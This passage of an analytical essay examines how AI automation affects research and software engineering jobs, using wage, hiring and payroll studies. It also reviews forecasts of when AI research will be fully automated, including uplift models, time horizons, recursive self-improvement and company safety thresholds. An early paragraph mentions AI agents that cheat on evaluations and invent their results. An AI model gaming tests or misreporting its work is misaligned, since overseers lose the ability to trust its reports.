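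In *Tasks at work* (2025), Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo estimated both effects by comparing how 500 groups of American workers, defined by characteristics such as education, age and gender, fared between 1980 and 2016. In a group that lost 10% of its tasks to automation, wages fell by 12% relative to other groups and hours worked per person fell by 8.2%. In a group that gained 10% in new tasks, relative wages rose by 8.5% and hours by 26%. By these estimates, a group that lost 10% of its tasks would need about 3% in new tasks to recover its hours and about 14% to recover its wages. These are comparisons between groups, so they don't show how automation affected workers as a whole.

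AI has already created new tasks for research engineers, such as designing evaluations that agents can't cheat on, checking whether an agent invented its results, and writing down the context that agents need. Most of this work takes experience, so it will tend to go to senior engineers. Junior engineers are more likely to lose tasks, because they often learn the job by writing first versions of code and fixing routine bugs. OpenAI describes its system as an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

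AI may take over the new tasks too. Reviewing AI-written code was a growing task for people until Anthropic had Claude read every proposed change as well. Reinstatement protects jobs only if new tasks appear faster than AI learns to do them.

### Whether AI takes the expert part of the job

Automation can raise pay in an occupation while reducing the number of people in it. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares two kinds of clerk who both lost routine tasks to computers. The table shows the paper's estimates for the United States, with average hourly wages adjusted for inflation.

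| Occupation | Workers in 1980 | Workers in 2018 | Wage in 1980 | Wage in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Computers took over basic bookkeeping and left accounting clerks with the harder problems. Fewer people could do the job, and those who could earned more. Inventory clerks lost the tasks that took the most training, such as checking prices and compiling inventories, and kept the counting and stocking. More people could do that job, and it paid less. Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They accept that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen because demand for their work was limited, rather than because fewer people could do it. In the employment rule, that would mean an $e$ below 1.

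Harford (2025), in *Whose job is safe from AI?*, suggests that workers ask whether AI will do the most skilled part of their job or the dull part. Junior and senior research engineers may answer differently for the same task. A senior engineer writes code mostly to test ideas. If AI takes over the coding, the job depends more on research taste, and a company will pay more for the few people who have it. For a junior engineer, coding is often the most skilled part of the job. If AI takes it over, Autor and Thompson's model would predict that the junior job becomes easier to get, pays less, and employs more people. If AI acquires research taste, senior engineers could lose their advantage in the same way.

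Engineers at the same level can also fare differently. In *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, Freund and Mann (2025) estimated how skills vary among American workers and simulated what happens when language models automate information-processing tasks. In the simulation, people who had chosen an office job because they were good at those tasks left it and lost wages, while people who were better at coordination or dealing with customers stayed and earned more. People who moved into the job after automation removed the part they were bad at gained the most. At an AI company, an excellent programmer with average judgement could similarly lose out to a scientist with good ideas who never learned to program well. These results are simulated for the whole economy, so they show what could happen, not what has happened to engineers.

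### Who gets the remaining tasks

Autor and Thompson's prediction for junior engineers assumes that junior engineers keep the parts of their job that AI doesn't automate. A company could instead give those tasks to someone else. Gans gives the example of a radiologist whose hospital starts using AI to read scans. The hospital could combine the remaining tasks, talking to other doctors and monitoring the AI, in one broad job, or give each to a different specialist. Skills that hardly affected pay before could then become the most valuable.

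In Gans's model of how firms divide work into jobs, a person's wage depends on the most expert task they do. Having a senior engineer write simple code is therefore expensive, but a junior engineer would first have to learn what the senior engineer already knows about the project. If an AI agent can write the code but works well only for someone who knows the project, the senior engineer runs the agent and their job becomes broader. This can preserve the senior job while eliminating the job of the junior engineer who used to write the code.

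For example, a senior engineer might have had two juniors, one writing experiment code and one watching the runs. If agents now do both tasks, the senior engineer may find it faster to instruct them directly than to explain the results to a junior who then instructs them. The senior engineer's knowledge of the project, which protects their own job, then puts the juniors' jobs at risk. If agents instead become so standardised that anyone can use them without knowing the project, Gans's model predicts that firms will split jobs up, which would weaken the senior engineer's position.

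### Headcount at AI companies

So far AI companies have hired quickly. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports that Anthropic employed 5,300 people at the end of September 2026, up from about 940 twenty-one months earlier. In the last year of that period, headcount rose by about 170% and revenue by about 1,200%. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?* counts 954 active job postings at the company in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026* cites a March newspaper report that OpenAI planned to grow from 4,500 to 8,000 people during 2026, with many of the new hires in engineering and research.

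This is good evidence that heavy use of AI doesn't force a company to shrink, but weak evidence that AI caused the hiring. If we put an uplift of 2.5 and a 2.7-fold rise in headcount into the employment rule, we get an elasticity of about 2.1. But that credits cheaper research with all of the growth, when Anthropic also had far more customers, money and chips than a year earlier. It might have hired even more people without AI.

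The headcounts also cover whole companies. OpenAI wanted to hire salespeople and specialists who help businesses use its tools, and Anthropic's figures don't show how many of its new employees are research engineers. A company could triple in size while its research teams stopped taking on juniors. To tell these possibilities apart, we would need to know how many research engineers each company has at each level of seniority and how many chips are available to them. Neither company has published this.

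### Software engineers elsewhere

The data on software engineers in general are much better than the data on research engineers. Both groups use the same tools, but most software engineers' employers don't face the same race for better models or shortage of chips.

The total number of jobs has not fallen. Lemire (2026), in *The data does not show mass unemployment*, finds that software developers made up a larger share of the US population in 2025 than in 2021, and that their average pay had risen slightly. However, job growth has slowed, according to a Federal Reserve study of programming-heavy occupations, which make up about 3.7% of American workers (The Decoder, *US programmer job growth nearly halved since ChatGPT launched, Fed study finds*).

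Software job postings on the job site Indeed have partly recovered. According to IBTimes Australia's *How Many US Programmer Jobs Has AI Replaced in 2026?*, Indeed's index of these postings fell from a peak of 233.8 in 2022 to 61.1 in May 2025 and was back up to 78.1 in October 2026. AI can't explain the start of the fall, because postings peaked in early 2022, after a pandemic hiring boom, and ChatGPT didn't come out until that November. The recovery shows that employers' demand for developers can grow while coding agents improve rapidly, but it doesn't show that AI creates jobs.

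Senior positions accounted for 71% of the growth in developer postings between May 2025 and May 2026, according to UA.News' *US developer job openings rise nearly 15% despite AI*. An Indeed economist quoted in the article says companies need developers to oversee AI's output and help clients use the technology, which fits the idea that new tasks go mainly to senior staff.

The best evidence that AI has reduced junior employment comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses data up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest American payroll software provider. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 16% relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of experienced workers remained stable. The analysis controls for shocks that affect a whole firm, so general cutbacks can't easily explain the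 difference. Results were similar when technology companies were excluded, and the losses were concentrated in occupations where AI automates work rather than assists with it.

Employers mostly adjusted the number of young workers rather than their pay. This fits Gans's account, in which the junior role disappears, better than it fits the history of the inventory clerks, whose job became easier to get and paid less.

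Causes other than AI also affect young programmers' job prospects. The Korea Times' *As coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (2026) reports that recent computing graduates have an unemployment rate of about 7.1%, but also that their number tripled in a decade to about 362,000 in 2024. Many of them would have struggled to find work after the pandemic boom even without AI.

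商傳媒's *ChatGPT衝擊* (2026), however, describes an analysis of more than 21,500 American companies by Ramp, a financial technology firm, and Revelio Labs. Companies that spent more on AI grew their workforce by about 10% and their junior hiring by about 12%. But companies that are already growing have more money for both AI and staff, so the spending on AI may not have caused the hiring.

Employers' explanations for layoffs are even less reliable. IBTimes Australia reports that American employers blamed AI for 121,401 announced job cuts in the first ten months of 2026, about a fifth of the total. The monthly figure fell from 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October. AI didn't become less capable over those months, so the numbers probably depend more on which reasons employers wanted to give than on what AI could do. Some of the cuts may also pay for AI without AI doing the work. Andy Challenger, whose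 firm collects the figures, says the money for those roles is going to AI even where AI isn't replacing the jobs.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of computer programmers, who write code to a specification, to fall by 7% between 2025 and 2035. It expects the number of software developers, who design systems and take responsibility for them, to grow by 10%. A research engineer's job is closer to the developer's, but these projections depend on AI not learning to do the developer's work in the meantime.

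*Hay más empleos para programadores, pero la IA complica el camino* (Expansión, 2026) warns that employers who hire few juniors now may have too few experienced engineers later. That risk would normally give a company a reason to keep training people, but the reason is weaker for an AI company that expects to automate the senior job too. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and a graduate it hired today would have little more than a year to become a senior engineer before then.

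## From automated tasks to a forecast of full automation

OpenAI set itself the target of March 2028. Forecasters who want an independent date usually take a measure on which AI has been improving, extend the trend, and decide which value would count as full automation. Epoch AI calls this the bread and butter of AI forecasting, but warns that people tend to extrapolate whatever is easiest to measure.

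The usual choices are the share of tasks that AI automates, the uplift it gives people, and the *time horizon*. The time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

| Quantity | Trend | Value that stands for automation | Missing part of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks | Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August | Close to 100%, at whatever level of automation the forecaster chooses | Links between tasks, and the supervision that remains |
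| Time horizon | Doubles every 3.5 to 4.5 months | One year at 80% success, for the Automated Coder | Work without a clear test of success |
| Uplift | Uplift minus one doubles every 5 months | 20, for the Automated Coder | What AI would produce without the person |

### Extending the task share and the time horizon

Anthropic's figures for the share of work Claude leads can't by themselves give a date for full automation, because a human still supervises that work. Claude led about 1% of the work in February and about 25% in August. The ratio of work it led to work it didn't lead doubled roughly every five weeks, and at that pace Claude would lead 95% of the work by March 2027. Replacing the human supervisor would require full autonomy, however, and Anthropic's figure for that was zero in August, so there is no trend to extrapolate.

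Automating nearly all of a job's tasks still leaves some work for a person. According to METR's *Notes*, an eight-parameter model that Thomas Kwa published in February 2026 predicts 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. By Amdahl's law, the remaining 1% would limit the speedup to a factor of 100.

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can manage, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR measures it on a set of mostly software tasks. METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, a 3.3-fold rise per year. For recent models, *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months, a tenfold rise per year.

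In spring 2026 the AI Futures Project used doubling times of 4 and 4.5 months to estimate when AI would reach the Automated Coder milestone. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had thought the milestone required an 80% time horizon of three years. He lowered this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. With a four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

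Few tasks in an engineer's job take a year, so the long horizon requirement is mostly an allowance for everything that makes the job harder than the benchmark, such as unclear goals and several projects at once. Nobody knows how large that allowance should be, and the AI Futures Project concedes that perhaps no finite horizon would be enough.

Forecasters also disagree about whether the doublings will speed up. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview in early 2026 at four hours. Going from four hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes nine doublings, or three years at four months each, so forecasters who give a date much earlier than 2029 have to assume that the doublings will speed up.

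Naam's main complaint is that the benchmark doesn't resemble the work. He finds that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks inside AI companies that would take a person about 9 minutes at Google, or 16 minutes at OpenAI after an adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The time horizons that people infer from general capability scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Some of the gap arises because METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times as fast.

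A constant 33-fold gap equals about 20 months of progress at a four-month doubling time. It delays a forecast only if the forecaster made no allowance for it, and requiring a horizon of a whole year is a large allowance. Naam also found that the horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. This is more damaging because it would make the trend itself wrong. But researchers may have given AI harder tasks of the same length as it improved, which would hide some of its progress.

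### The uplift forecast worked through

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project preferred to extrapolate uplift. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, start from the gain that AI brings to coding. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the gain is uplift minus one, and they assume that it grows exponentially. If $U_0$ is the uplift today, $U^*$ the uplift at the Automated Coder milestone and $D$ the doubling time, the wait is

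$$t = D \times \log_2\left(\frac{U^* - 1}{U_0 - 1}\right)$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 at the milestone and a doubling time of 5 months. The gain (uplift minus 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. The first row below is his case, and the others change one number at a time.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift at the milestone | Doublings | Wait | Date |
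|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 4.2 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 1.5 | 5 months | 20 | 5.2 | 26 months | October 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 5.0 | 25 months | September 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 4.2 | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 2 | 8 months | 20 | 4.2 | 34 months | June 2029 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 8.9 | 44 months | April 2030 |

Halving today's gain adds one doubling to the forecast, and raising the target from 20 to 32 adds less than one. Mistakes about either number therefore change the forecast fairly little, unless AI hardly helps at all. The 1.04 figure comes from METR's second trial, and Kokotajlo treats it as roughly the lowest possible value. The forecast depends more on the doubling time, for which there is little evidence.

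In Anthropic's staff surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The gain, meaning the amount above 1, grew twelvefold from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The project lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above the company's long-term trend, and Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly to defer to colleagues who expected slower growth. The project points out that if staff exaggerate their gains by the same factor every time, the exaggeration does not affect the doubling time. But the first survey covered only 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, and if the true starting value was 1.5 rather than 1.25, the gain grew only sixfold.

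The forecast accounts for the difference between helping with a job and doing it through its target uplift of 20. The project's full model assumes a range of coding tasks from easy to hard and estimates how much faster engineers would be by the time AI could do them all. The median estimate is 32. The project lowers it to 20 because the model ignores that AI can complete coding tasks less efficiently than people would. Nobody has measured either number, and a company could reach an uplift of 20 with AI that still fails without supervision.

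Brendan Halstead worries that progress could slow before then. AI's poor judgement about its own work and its failures to do what people intend already limit uplift. If AI improves more slowly in these areas than in technical skill, these weaknesses could come to limit the whole trend.

Kokotajlo finds it reassuring that uplift, time horizons and AI companies' revenue all gave similar dates. He chose the parameters before seeing the results, but he chose all of them himself, and the project accepts that its existing views may have influenced the choices. The three forecasters' overall medians for the Automated Coder were far apart: November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Eli Lifland. Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

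### A ceiling above 100%

In the project's full model, the share of coding tasks that AI automates follows an S-shaped curve as AI becomes more capable. The curve's ceiling is above 100%, which lets the curve cross 100% at some attainable level of capability instead of approaching it forever. Shares above 100% have no meaning in themselves.

A simplified version shows the effect. Let $s$ be the automated share, $L$ the ceiling and $x$ the level of capability. The S-curve is $s = L/(1+e^{-x})$. If AI does its tasks instantly and Amdahl's law holds, uplift is $1/(1-s)$, so

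$$U - 1 = \frac{s}{1-s} = \frac{L}{e^{-x} - (L-1)}$$

With a ceiling of 100%, $L$ is 1 and the right-hand side becomes $e^{x}$. The gain then doubles at a constant rate forever, as in the simple forecast. With a higher ceiling, the denominator reaches zero at a finite level of capability, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. Both curves in the table start at 50%, and capability grows at the pace that makes the gain double every five months with the 100% ceiling.

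| Months | Share with a 100% ceiling | Uplift | Share with a 105% ceiling | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 | 50% | 2 |
| 5 | 67% | 3 | 68% | 3.1 |
| 10 | 80% | 5 | 82% | 5.7 |
| 15 | 89% | 9 | 92% | 13 |
| 20 | 94% | 17 | 98% | 57 |
| 22 | 96% | 23 | 100% | no limit |

A ceiling of exactly 100% would mean that people remain better than AI at some important coding tasks, however capable it becomes. The project considers this unrealistic, and for coding it probably is. But the two curves are almost the same for the first ten months, so we can't tell them apart from present data, and whether any work remains for people is an assumption of the forecast.

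### When the last human task goes

The curve also matters because fully automating a job has different effects from almost fully automating it. *Automation, Partial and Full* (Growiec, 2021) models a task with two essential parts, such as writing code and judging results. Machines can replace people within each part, but neither part can make up for a lack of the other.

Let $T_1$ and $T_2$ be the work done on the two parts, and let output be $4/(1/T_1 + 1/T_2)$, a CES formula with an elasticity of 0.5. There is one unit of human work, and people work where they are most useful. The table compares a world where only people can do the second part with one where machines can do both equally well.

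| Machine work per unit of human work | Output if one part needs people | People's share of income | Output if machines can do both | People's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 2 | 50% |
| 9 | 3.6 | 90% | 10 | 10% |
| 99 | 3.96 | 99% | 100 | 1% |

As long as one part of the work needs people, output can never rise above 4, and nearly all the income eventually goes to the people doing that part. If machines become able to do it when there are already 99 units of machine work, output jumps from about 4 to 100. With only one unit, output would not jump. The jump is large because so much machine work has accumulated by the time the last human task is automated. Automating that task also makes people's work almost worthless.

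Growiec's example is photography. Kodak automated many steps and still employed about 145,000 people at its peak, whereas Instagram, which began with a team of fifteen, could deliver a picture with no human work. The comparison understates the work behind Instagram, since other companies' employees made the phones and the networks. The model also assumes that machines match people at the final part from the start. If an AI took over research judgement gradually, and did it badly at first, the curve would bend rather than jump.

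Automating the last human task in AI research would also close a feedback loop. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the simplest version, in which better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers find still better algorithms. Whether progress then accelerates depends on how much more research each doubling of efficiency needs than the last. Suppose each doubling also doubles the number of AI researchers, and the first takes six months. If each later doubling needs 1.6 times as much research as the one before, the second takes 4.8 months, the third takes 3.8, and in theory an unlimited number fit into 30 months. If each needs 2.5 times as much, the doublings take longer and longer.

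In METR's *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham summarise a paper they wrote with seven other economists. They call feedback strong enough to produce the first case "self-sustaining acceleration". They avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" because some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research and others only for fully autonomous growth. Of the links in this feedback, they know least about how much a more capable model speeds up the search for better algorithms.

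They list several things that could make an acceleration fizzle out, including shortages of data, of chips for training and running models, and of experiments. AI might also improve only in skills specific to research. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. METR later saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks at Anthropic, according to The Indian Express.

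Chips are the most obvious candidate for the next bottleneck. In Growiec's terms, running experiments may be another essential part of the task, one that no amount of thinking can replace. Growth would then be limited by a shortage of chips instead of a shortage of people. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure whether labour can replace computing power in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. One version of their model implied that labour can readily replace computing power, and the other that it can't. Research may also be hard to do in parallel, because later experiments depend on earlier results. A thousand copies of an AI researcher may not learn in a day what one would learn in a thousand days. Epoch AI notes that this has rarely been what limits research most, but it could become the main limit if the number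 of researchers grows extremely quickly.

### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's assessment of Anthropic changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from it that AI now makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. In August, the chance of so large an effect by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all now think a *Superhuman AI Researcher* will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They put the chance that *Top-Expert-Dominating AI*, which beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028 at 35 to 65%.

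A company has a Superhuman AI Researcher when it would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. This is a demanding version of parity, but the comparison is with researchers who have no AI, so a company that dismissed its researchers at that point could still lose output.

The project's methods give somewhat different dates for full automation. Extending the trend in AI's research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's automation levels gives late 2027, and staff's own estimates of their uplift give mid-2028. The earliest date, February 2027, comes from running the August model many times and keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate for November. That date moves later if the runs must also match a smaller effect in May.

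That filtered result deserves the least trust, because when something happens that a model gave a very low probability, the runs that survive filtering are its most extreme ones, and nobody has tested whether they are realistic. The model is also very sensitive to its inputs. When *Over eight months of progress in two* (2026) set the doubling time for the time horizon to one month and left the other settings unchanged, the model forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher in January 2027.

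The agreement between the other methods is also weaker evidence than it looks, because those methods rely heavily on data from one company. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks METR's report is "missing too much" after Anthropic's redactions. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Naam adds that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs, though their analysis does not settle AI's contribution.

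The project has also revised its forecast before. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, showed AI automating coding in 2027. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* reports that eight months later, the project's new model put this in the 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. In August 2026 the project judged that the world was moving 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario, and in November that AI's effect on research was five months ahead of the scenario. Changing a forecast when evidence arrives is sensible, but revisions this large suggest that the next report could shift the dates by years again.

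| Forecaster | When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa | February 2026 | 99% automation of AI research | About 2032 |
| Cotra | Earlier in 2026 | Adequacy, then parity, then supremacy | A couple of years, a couple more, then within one more |
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Automated Coder | Median of November 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% before 2029 |
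| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |

Much of the spread in forecasts comes from using different milestones. Ajeya Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that when someone expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median time until it arrives. She expected adequacy about two years after she wrote and supremacy about five. Kokotajlo based his two August forecasts on the same evidence, but expected the Automated Coder in 15 months and the Superhuman AI Researcher in about 28.

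Cotra made those forecasts before METR's report. In November she wrote that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings implies superintelligence within a year, because researchers with better AI build better AI sooner. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at slightly below 50%, and says he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also warns that small differences in how fast an exponential accelerates can greatly change the forecast dates.

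### Thresholds in company safety policies

AI companies have their own milestones, which trigger safety measures. Under Anthropic's policy, as described in Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic said in a stock-market filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra concluded from METR's report that it already had. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it has observed from current models.

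The words "or expect" mean that a forecast is enough, so Anthropic could meet its threshold without determining whether progress had already doubled. The threshold also concerns the speed of progress, and Anthropic met it while people still directed most of the research and the company was hiring quickly.

A doubling of progress implies a large change in the job. Cotra reasons much as Greenblatt did, but gives researchers and experiments equal weight, and gets a researcher uplift of four to nine. She raises this to about 10 because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Greenblatt's rule gave about 5, and Anthropic had estimated 40 in the spring, so the same speed threshold could mean very different amounts of automation.

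OpenAI's 2025 safety framework rated a model "High" for AI self-improvement if, compared with 2024, it helped as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. therandomarchivist reports in *2027* that OpenAI has given GPT-6.2 Astra this rating. If that definition still applied, the rating means that the model gives researchers as much help as an extra colleague would, but it doesn't establish whether the model could replace any existing colleague. The next level, "Critical", required either a superhuman research agent or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

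Google DeepMind's 2025 framework included a threshold much closer to job replacement. A model would reach that threshold if it could fully automate the work of any team of Google's AI researchers at a comparable total cost. A company could pass Anthropic's threshold and OpenAI's "High" threshold years before reaching this one.

### Progress by routes unlike human research

Epoch AI cautions that AI may not follow human workflows, so a forecast that counts human tasks can understate automation. Suppose 10 of 60 tasks exist only because people need to inform and persuade one another. If AI could do the other 50, a forecaster would count 83% automation even though AI could already do everything the research needs. New tasks can cause a forecast to overstate automation. A list from 2024 would probably not include checking whether an agent invented its results, so AI could automate every task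 on the list while important work remained.

AI might also avoid the hardest tasks by doing far more of the easy ones. An AI with mediocre taste could run all hundred candidate experiments if each needs little compute, instead of picking out a promising one as a skilled researcher would. Anthropic's nine agents worked partly this way, though their method didn't transfer cleanly to a large model. A company can't run a hundred experiments when each one occupies thousands of chips, so this approach probably reduces the need for taste much more in small experiments than in large ones.

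So far there is little sign of AI systems doing research very differently from humans, and even the record-breaking chip code resembled the best human work. But evaluators mostly design their tests around human tasks, so they would be slow to notice a different kind of research.

The objection weakens the share of tasks most, but it also considerably weakens the time horizon, which measures AI's work in human hours. It affects uplift less because uplift compares results, and the project's lower target of 20 already allows for AI that works differently from people. Forecasters can also make predictions without using tasks. Epoch AI gives the example of *Situational Awareness*, which extends the growth of *effective compute*, a measure that combines chips and better algorithms, until it reaches the level of an automated researcher. But forecasters then have to guess how much effective compute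 it takes to match a researcher.

A company could test the objection directly by giving agents part of its research budget for several months and judging them only by whether its models improved.
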